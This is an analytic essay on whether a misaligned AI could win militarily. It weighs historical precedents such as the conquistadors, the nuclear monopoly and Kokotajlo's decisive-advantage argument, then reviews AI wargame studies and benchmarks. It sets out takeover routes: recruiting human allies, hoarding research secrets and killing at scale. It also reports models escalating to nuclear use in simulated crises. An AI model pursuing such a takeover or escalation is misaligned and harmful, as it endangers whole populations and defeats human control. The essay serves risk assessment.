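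Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner that states would fear falling behind, but they disagree about what would follow. Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could produce a stable balance if governments communicate clearly about escalation, allow some transparency into data centres and build them far from cities. Aschenbrenner expects states to race, because any agreement would be too easy to break when a few months might decide the outcome. He wants democracies to keep a lead large enough that they can use part of it to work on safety.

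A misaligned AI's chances of winning would depend heavily on whether its own government still trusted it. If so, that country's armed forces would defend the AI's data centres against sabotage.

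## What do past shifts in military power suggest?

Nobody has fought a war against an AI, so both sides of the debate use evidence from wars between people. Those who take the danger seriously cite small forces that conquered empires, while sceptics cite strong states that failed to subdue weak ones. For each case, it helps to know who had the advantage, how large it was, how long it lasted and what else could explain the result.

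### The conquistadors and their allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally take over a large part of the world. If so, an AI that began with few resources might not need godlike technology to win.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés recruited allies on his way inland and took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The city rose against the Spaniards in mid-1520, and they fought their way out with heavy losses. They began the final assault on the city in May 1521 and won.

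Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him and later through puppets, but Spain did not complete its control until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years. Some of his opponents had more cannon.

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their guns took about two minutes to reload. According to Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks experience accounted for the rest of their advantage. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for a century. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors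 with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

Historians put more weight on the local people who fought alongside the invaders. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes rival states, many of which wanted help against the Aztecs. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army.

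Kokotajlo accepts this and builds on it. In the talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to face everyone at once. This seems to describe what happened in Mexico better than a comparison of the two sides' total strength does. By this account, an AI would need factions willing to fight beside it. Cortés's allies could reasonably treat the Spaniards as one more party to an old quarrel, and learned only later that Spain would break its treaties with them. Decades of warnings about AI might make allies harder for it to find, though a government losing a war could ignore those warnings.

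Disease is the other main explanation. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) stresses that Europeans had some immunity to infections that devastated the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir, and the civil war that followed was barely over when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that the epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, and that smallpox played no part in Albuquerque's success.

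Even if disease had cut the Incas' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 men. But an epidemic that kills rulers and generals can weaken a state out of proportion to the death toll. The cases from the Americas therefore support only the narrower claim that a small, experienced force can take over a large society that is already divided and in chaos.

Disease does not complicate the Portuguese case, but the conquest was less impressive because Albuquerque wanted ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and the Mapuche of southern Chile held out against Spain for centuries. Europeans with similar weapons and experience could lose to opponents who stayed organised.

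### Omdurman and Adwa

Industrial weapons gave European armies a much larger advantage. On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener met roughly 50,000 soldiers of Sudan's Mahdist state outside Omdurman. Kitchener had machine guns, modern rifles and artillery, and gunboats on the Nile. About 11,000 Mahdist soldiers died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's, a ratio of nearly 230 to 1.

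Lanchester's square law gives a rough measure of the gap:

relative effectiveness = ratio of losses × ratio of numbers ≈ 229 × (50,000 ÷ 26,000) ≈ 440

RAND's ceiling for a quality advantage over a sophisticated opponent was nine. Omdurman shows that the advantage can be far larger when one side has weapons the other cannot counter. But the Omdurman figure also reflects the Mahdists' tactics, since they charged across open ground in daylight and most never got close enough to use their weapons.

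Britain had held an industrial lead for decades without gaining control of Sudan. The Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885. The battle of Omdurman was over in a morning, but Kitchener's campaign took more than two years, and he had to build a railway across the desert to supply it.

On 1 March 1896, two years before Omdurman, an Italian army of about 17,000 attacked an Ethiopian force of perhaps 100,000 under Emperor Menelik II at Adwa. The Italian army was defeated, with some 6,000 dead. Menelik had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. The Italian brigades also lost contact with one another during a night march, so the Ethiopians could defeat them separately. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year.

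Italy still had far more industry than Ethiopia, but Menelik had bought enough European weapons to remove most of Italy's advantage on the battlefield. He could do this because several European states were competing for influence and willing to sell. People fighting an AI would have a similar opportunity only if somebody outside the AI's control made comparable weapons. Ethiopia's victory at Adwa held Italy off only until 1935, when Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas. It occupied the country until 1941.

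### Winning battles without gaining control

Stronger armies have often lost wars despite winning most of the battles. The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost 20 years with complete control of the air, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces were leaving. North Vietnam and its allies in the south also outlasted an opponent with far more firepower.

A wider count of wars supports the same conclusion as these famous cases. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars since 1800 between sides of very unequal strength. The weaker side won about 12% of those fought in the first half of the nineteenth century and more than half of those fought after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes these results to strategy, arguing that the weaker side does better when it refuses to fight the kind of war its opponent has prepared for.

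Mechanisation may even have made armies worse at defeating insurgents. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argue that this happened because soldiers in vehicles learn less from the local population. Nineteenth-century soldiers who lived off the land had to deal with the people around them, so they had a better idea of who was fighting them.

A misaligned AI might escape some of these difficulties. The Americans could go home, and their voters eventually wanted them to, but an AI would have no voters. It might also be willing to kill on a scale that most modern governments reject, or able to watch a population much more closely than soldiers can. So although the insurgencies are strong evidence that destroying an army does not make people obey, they are poor evidence that an AI would fail if it did not need people to obey it.

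### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest modern precedent for a single power with an overwhelming new weapon, and it did not disarm the Soviet Union or make it obedient. The monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

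American officials tried to use the bomb as a threat. Battle (2026) recounts in *Atomic Cowboys* that Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister in September 1945 to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket". But the United States had very few bombs. About a month after Hiroshima, air force planners requested at least 123, and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two. In early 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for about seven, none of them fully assembled.

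Delivery was another problem. By 1947, according to Battle, the new Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers that could carry atomic weapons, and a civilian commission controlled the bombs. Some targets were so far away that crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so planners relied heavily on interviews with former enemy soldiers who had fought there. One war plan assumed at least 100 bombs, but the stockpile had barely reached 50 by June 1948.

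The bombs might not have won the war even if they had all reached their targets. The Harmon Report of 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the public's will to fight, and could unite the population (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The Soviet Union had kept fighting through enormous losses a few years earlier.

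The Soviet Union could also have struck back without atomic weapons. The United States had cut its forces from 12 million people to two million by July 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, while the Soviet Union still had the world's largest army. In 1948, according to Battle, 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions faced fewer than 20 American and Western European ones. The United States would probably have lost its allies in Europe if it had launched an atomic attack on Moscow.

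Some of the restraint was deliberate. Washington offered to scrap its arsenal once an international agency controlled dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviets resisted, as Andrew Brown recounts. President Truman wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". The air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college in 1950 after he publicly recommended a preventive attack. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb against Japan, and that the one major decision he did make was a very different one, which he did not fully understand until after the bombing. Wellerstein considers the weight of that decision and misunderstanding the major reason nobody has used nuclear weapons since.

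Gentile warns against overstating American restraint in this period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman a report proposing that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. They marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention and did not try to discredit them. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), Quester sets out the case for a preventive war and challenges the assumption that the United States would never have considered one.

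Only some of these reasons would apply to an AI. A misaligned system might not share Truman's misgivings or the American reluctance to strike first. But it would still need enough weapons, a way to deliver them and good information about its targets, and it would have to prevent its opponent from retaliating with its surviving forces. The United States, the richest country in the world, had not solved these problems after four years, although it was also demobilising and capping its military budget. A leader that put all its resources into the effort could have gone much faster.

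American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on its length, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The United States kept some of its advantage after the monopoly ended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* dates the end of much of it to the early 1960s, and the United States did not turn this longer lead into domination either.

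The analogy is limited because a bomb can only destroy, so it could not help the United States build the bombers or find the targets it lacked. Scholars generally treat AI as a general-purpose technology, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), so a lead in AI might help its holder do both. That makes the American failure less conclusive as evidence about AI.

### Why armies change slowly

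New weapons do little until an organisation learns to use them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much a force must change to use it. Adoption is less expensive if the technology also has commercial uses. The force may have to retrain its people, break up established branches or change what it considers its main job.

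The aircraft carrier required both a lot of money and major organisational change. Britain pioneered it during the First World War, but the United States and Japan had overtaken Britain by the Second, and few navies have mastered it. Suicide bombing costs little money but requires major organisational change. Horowitz finds that newer groups adopted it more readily than older ones such as the Provisional IRA, which had established ways of fighting. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation, so they tend to favour states that are already rich.

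In Horowitz's theory, an innovation that requires a lot of reorganisation spreads slowly. The first to master it keeps the advantage for longer, and may be a newcomer with fewer old habits to unlearn. Military AI seems to fit this, since anyone can buy a good model but few armies have reorganised around one. An AI that built its own force would be an extreme example of such a newcomer. If it hoped to seize an existing force instead, slow adoption would leave it less to seize.

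Horse cavalry is the standard example of an army holding on to outdated methods. Steckler notes that some American units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted troops obsolete. Edward Katzenbach's 1958 essay *The Horse Cavalry in the Twentieth Century* attributes much of the delay to sentiment and institutional loyalty. Armies also had practical reasons to keep horses, which could cross ground that early trucks could not. Even the German army of the Second World War, known for its tanks, depended on horses for much of its transport.

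War can speed up the development of weapons. Britain formed a committee on "landships" in February 1915 and had tanks in battle by September 1916. Learning to use them well took much longer. In May 1940, France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and many of the French ones had thicker armour and better guns. But Germany concentrated its tanks, gave them radios and coordinated them with aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks.

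Germany's defeat of France in 1940 may be the best historical evidence that skill alone can beat a great power quickly. Germany had no important technology that France lacked. But French commanders made serious errors, including leaving the Ardennes lightly defended, and the attack could easily have failed. Germany's advantage then faded as its opponents learned from it and outproduced it.

Nobody knows how armies would cope if technology changed much faster. OpenAI concedes that neither military structures nor experience would prepare anyone for a century of progress in military science every decade. If an army needs 20 years to absorb one generation of weapons, its training would always be out of date at that pace.

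### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which technology advanced abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers collected past records for each trend, estimated the previous rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called jumps of more than 100 years large, and judged a jump robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

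Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Such a jump occurred in 32% of the trends, but the researchers chose technologies because they seemed likely to show one, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. The researchers also expected to have made minor errors, because much of the historical data was unreliable.

Three of the ten events were new weapons. The last column of the table adds what happened next.

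| Weapon | What changed | Size of jump | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Its shells climbed about 25 miles | 227 years | Germany lost the war that year |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | It released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT | About 7,000 years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York took 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | About 500 years | The United States flew one over its full range in 1958 |

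The size of a technological jump was a poor guide to how much power the leader gained. The Paris Gun could hit a city from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and its barrel wore out quickly. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear early improvement in damage per dollar. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that jumps were more common in single features of a technology than in measures of its overall performance.

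Trends in AI itself were fairly smooth. The strength of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition accuracy when the influential AlexNet system appeared in 2012. Neither trend covers today's general-purpose models.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an unexpected jump in AI would be a reason to prepare for faster progress afterwards.

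### Could a gradual race still produce a winner?

An AI project might not need a sudden jump to pull decisively ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) supposes that AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimates at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would then be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

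The argument starts by comparing countries across time with Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure strength. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to about a 91% chance of winning, if we ignore draws. Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had such a lead over the entire world of 30 years earlier. The Germany of 1939, for instance, might have beaten the whole world of 1910. If 30 years was enough then, 3 years would be enough at 10 times the pace, and about four months at 100 times.

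The thought experiment overstates the time traveller's advantage. The Germany of 1939 depended on foreign oil, ores and rubber, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied everything a modern air force needed. Kokotajlo also argues that each generation of warships made the last obsolete. That is broadly true, but rivals caught up quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a better one the next year. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a similar ship in service within three years. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no country got 30 years ahead.

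Kokotajlo thinks an AI project might manage the equivalent by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Britain tried and failed to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union, which still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. If research became 10 times faster, human spies would not speed up to match. But a thief who copies an AI model gets the finished product, while one who steals a blueprint still has to build a factory.

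*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws a different lesson from the same history, that the leading state will not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spreads gradually through many economies, as industrial technology did. A project that refuses to sell its discoveries also gives up income that its competitors can earn and spend on chips and research. Kokotajlo answers that investors or governments might fund a secretive leading project for several years, as they have funded unprofitable AI companies.

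Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in the argument. It assumed that a lead measured in years would survive a general speed-up in research. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival gains 30 new ones a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and can close the gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

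The correction makes a decisive lead less likely when most progress comes from public research, but it has much less effect when the leader makes most of its discoveries itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have a large enough lead. Such a company might also gain influence over a government instead of fighting it. The argument now depends on how much AI progress happens in private, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

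### A few famous wars

People remember the conquistadors because they won. If a tiny force attacking a great power succeeded one time in a hundred, a thousand attempts would produce about ten victories, and a reader who knew only about those victories would badly overestimate the chances of the next attempt. Asked about failed conquistadors during the talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that some attempts on India had probably failed too.

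Kokotajlo denies having picked only convenient examples, arguing that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. Kokotajlo also predicted a third from the first two, and found Albuquerque by looking for one. This is a reasonable argument that the conquests were not just luck. But if the three shared a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The Spanish and Portuguese learned from each other and from earlier expeditions, and Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés.

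Sceptics choose their cases too. Vietnam and Afghanistan are better known than the many rebellions that governments crushed. Arreguín-Toft's count is more useful for estimating how often the weak win, because it includes wars that nobody would pick as examples. It can't show how often an AI would win, since none of the wars involved one.

Every case above also had humans on both sides. The winners were rarely much more intelligent than the losers, and usually won because they had better weapons, more experience or a disorganized enemy. A superhuman AI might have a larger advantage than any of them. But the conquerors could march, eat local food, marry into local families and offer to share power in ways their allies understood. An AI would have to do without some of these abilities or find people to act for it.

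### Humans and chimpanzees

Some people therefore compare AI with a different species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls the worry the "gorilla problem", because gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Chimpanzees are in a similar position. Their population in Africa has fallen from perhaps a million in 1900 to probably fewer than 300,000 now. Humans caused this decline mainly by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, without needing an army to defeat them.

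This comparison does include a large difference in intelligence, and it shows that a more capable species can ruin a less capable one without meaning to. But our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it posed little threat to chimpanzees as a whole. One unarmed person would still lose a fight with a chimpanzee. People became so powerful by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations and by growing to a population of billions.

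An AI could shorten this process because it learns much of what humans know during training, but it would still need the machines. It would also face opponents who, unlike chimpanzees, designed it, can read some of its reasoning, control its electricity and have armies of their own. Humans have not always succeeded against other animals, either. They have never got rid of rats, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to clear emus from farmland in Western Australia. The birds scattered and the army gave up after a few weeks, though an AI that wanted the land more might have continued.

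## Can an AI's skill in strategy and war be tested?

Armies use wargames to test plans and train officers without fighting a war, and researchers now use them to test AI. In a typical wargame, players command opposing sides and choose their moves without knowing everything about the enemy. An umpire, or adjudicator, decides what each move achieves. In the 1820s, umpires settled clashes with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*).

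The result of a wargame depends on the umpire as well as the players. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise, a retired Marine general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet at the start. The organisers put the ships back because they had other things to test that required a fleet, but the American victory that followed is poor evidence about who would have won.

A single game also proves little, even with a fair umpire. League and Dawson (2026) complain in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that even wargames designed as experiments usually have too few runs and no proper controls. Players differ in background and mood, and a game encourages them to act when real leaders might wait. If one player would beat another 60% of the time, organisers need about 200 games to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even match. Few organisers can run that many games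 with human players, but AI players can replay a crisis thousands of times.

### From StarCraft to simulated crises

AI systems had beaten people at several war-like games before researchers turned to language models. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army. In 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and an AI later flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one. In 2022, Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. In 2026, an American system that had learned by playing against itself beat the world's best players of Stratego, in which players cannot see what the enemy's pieces are, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект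 впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026). All these games have fixed rules, and an AI can practise them millions of times, but nobody can practise a real war this way.

Language models can play without such training because they can read a briefing and write an order. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several of them in charge of invented countries. Most escalated their conflicts, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Much of the later research has followed this study in focusing on how aggressive the models are.

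### Why do models escalate?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's action with a more violent one and told only that side that it was an accident.

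In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

Payne's games had winners, so they give a little evidence about skill. Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. But a player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight of 12 by luck about 19% of the time. The difference between games with and without deadlines was more striking. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline, sometimes by striking late against opponents who had learned to expect restraint. Claude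 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who used only open-ended games would have badly misjudged how GPT-5.2 behaves with a deadline.

League and Dawson got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players avoided war, even in a version where Red had more tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that escalation may come from the objective more than from the model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered.

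In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing actual use, at 1.9% of answers.

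That figure is not as far from Payne's 95% as it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each of those 32 choices had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)³² ≈ 0.46

Nearly half of a model's games could therefore include a nuclear strike even if the model almost never recommends one when asked once. The rest of the gap may come from the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating, or from differences in the models and rules.

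The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. In this game, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

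### Comparisons with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities who had played four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland and the Arctic. The models got the same briefings and lists of actions. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to 16–33%.

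Each list had three to six actions, so a player choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about that often. This doesn't mean the models chose badly, because the students were not experts, and a brilliant move that no student had thought of would have counted against a model. Max Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts, and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts in a crisis between the United States and China. That study also measured a difference in behaviour, so it doesn't show who would have handled a real crisis better.

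Colonel Blotto is a simpler contest with a clear winner. In this game, which mathematicians have studied for a century, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran a version in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. An obvious plan is to send 11 to each. The winning entry sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13, which beats the obvious plan by five states to four because it spends few trips on the four states it loses.

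More than 200 volunteers entered the tournament, and when Dagaev and colleagues added strategies from popular language models, people took all of the top ten places. The models tended to submit simpler and more stereotyped plans. Entries closed in November 2025, so the models were probably much weaker than those of late 2026. The models also had no practice before submitting a plan, while the Stratego system had learned from games against itself. The tournament is good evidence that a model can write fluently about strategy and still play a simple strategic game worse than keen amateurs, but weak evidence about what a current model could do with time to practise.

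### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests battlefield judgement more directly. In each of its 136 scenarios, a model takes command of one side and writes a plan. The scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, mostly civil wars and insurgencies. The researchers reduced long wars to single engagements and replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general labels.

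A plan earns up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues convert the total into a score from 0 to 1 for decision quality. They score legal compliance separately, as the share of legal constraints the plan meets. Three AI judges scored the plans using checklists written by experts in military law.

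| Model | Decision quality, similar forces | Decision quality, forces unequal by more than 3 to 1 | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.92 | 0.73 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.69 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.51 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
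| Phi-3 Mini | 0.41 | 0.13 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.39 | 0.11 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop, which a unit in the field might need. They often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without identifying these places as legally protected.

Every model did worse when the forces were very unequal. Some plans had forces withdraw too early, and others included attacks that could not have worked. An AI that began a takeover with few forces would have to fight this kind of battle. Models also did worse in cities and mountains than in open country.

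Poor information hurt them even more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 across all the scenarios. Its score fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. When they instead replaced 40% with contradictory reports, the score fell to 0.48. Models that lacked details often just compared troop numbers, and models that received conflicting reports tended to rely on one and ignore the other. An army good at deception would try to exploit both habits.

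Li and colleagues emphasise the law because a test that counted only casualties or captured ground could reward a plan for committing war crimes. This emphasis suits a military deciding whether to buy a system, but legal compliance doesn't measure the ability to win, since a model can obey every rule and lose. Refusals are also hard to interpret. The three closed commercial models refused all the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, which were similarly violent. This looks more like caution about a sensitive topic than an understanding of what is dangerous.

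A more basic limitation of the decision quality scores is that the test has no opponent. A plan scores well if it matches a checklist written by lawyers, so a surprising plan that would have won might score badly. The three judges were also among the nine models tested, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, came first and second. Li and colleagues did check how well AI judges apply the law. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the models they tried as judges agreed with human experts an average of 89% of the time with a checklist and 71% without one.

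### When an AI is the umpire

Earlier research found that AI judges tend to favour text they recognise as their own. Epstein instead examined how much freedom the judge has. Wargamers distinguish three main types of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, the rules determine the outcome. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire can adjust that outcome, and in free adjudication the umpire decides alone.

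Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about the Hugging Face breach, keeping the die rolls but changing the umpire. For each action in the original games, a player had stated the odds of success, the umpire had set a target, and a roll of a 20-sided die had decided the result. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added a bonus of 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

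AI judges often disagreed with themselves when Epstein asked them to rule on the same actions again.

| Who decides | Outcomes that changed, Opus 5 | Outcomes that changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The judge adjusts the rulebook's target | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The judge sets the target alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed the outcome only about three percentage points more often than the judges' own inconsistency would explain. So the amount of freedom mattered more than the choice of judge.

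These changes are easy to miss. A panel of four AI judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. In a long campaign, the changes could add up. If a war turned on ten rulings and each had an independent 15% chance of coming out differently, the chance that at least one would change is

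1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

With a 3% chance for each ruling, it would be about 26%.

One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on a single action in each game. The agents did this in six of the nine games under the rulebook, and in six to nine when Epstein first tried the other umpires. A finding that depended on 190 rulings across the nine games was much more stable.

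The wargaming theorist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because the person who decides the result of each move controls the world that everyone else sees. Wargamers therefore write down the reason for each ruling, rotate adjudicators, use panels and let others review the record. Epstein recommends the same for tests with AI judges. Testers should use fixed rules to decide results wherever possible, and should publish how often a judge contradicts itself and how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

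Some of these remedies did not work well with AI. Panel members could say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. How much they disagreed did not help identify which outcomes were fragile. Epstein also measured only consistency, because there was no correct answer to compare the rulings with, and a rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time.

### Testing the ability to win

Most of these tests measure how aggressive or law-abiding a model is. None requires a model to keep an army supplied, replace its losses or build more weapons, or to fight a thinking opponent for months. Tests of whether a model can earn money or replicate itself cover a little of this, but separately from any fighting, so a model could do very well on every test above and still fail to keep an army supplied with fuel.

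The US Marine Corps has organised a contest that comes closer to testing the ability to win. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes online wargames, scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027, in which people play against an AI in simulations involving drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI to adapt its plans to what its opponent does. The players come from the armed forces, the civil service and defence companies.

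The tournament lasts four months, but it consists of separate games, so commanders don't carry losses from one game to the next. The AI also relies on specialised methods from game theory. A win would be good evidence that a machine can command better than trained people in a simulation, but weaker evidence that a general-purpose frontier model could.

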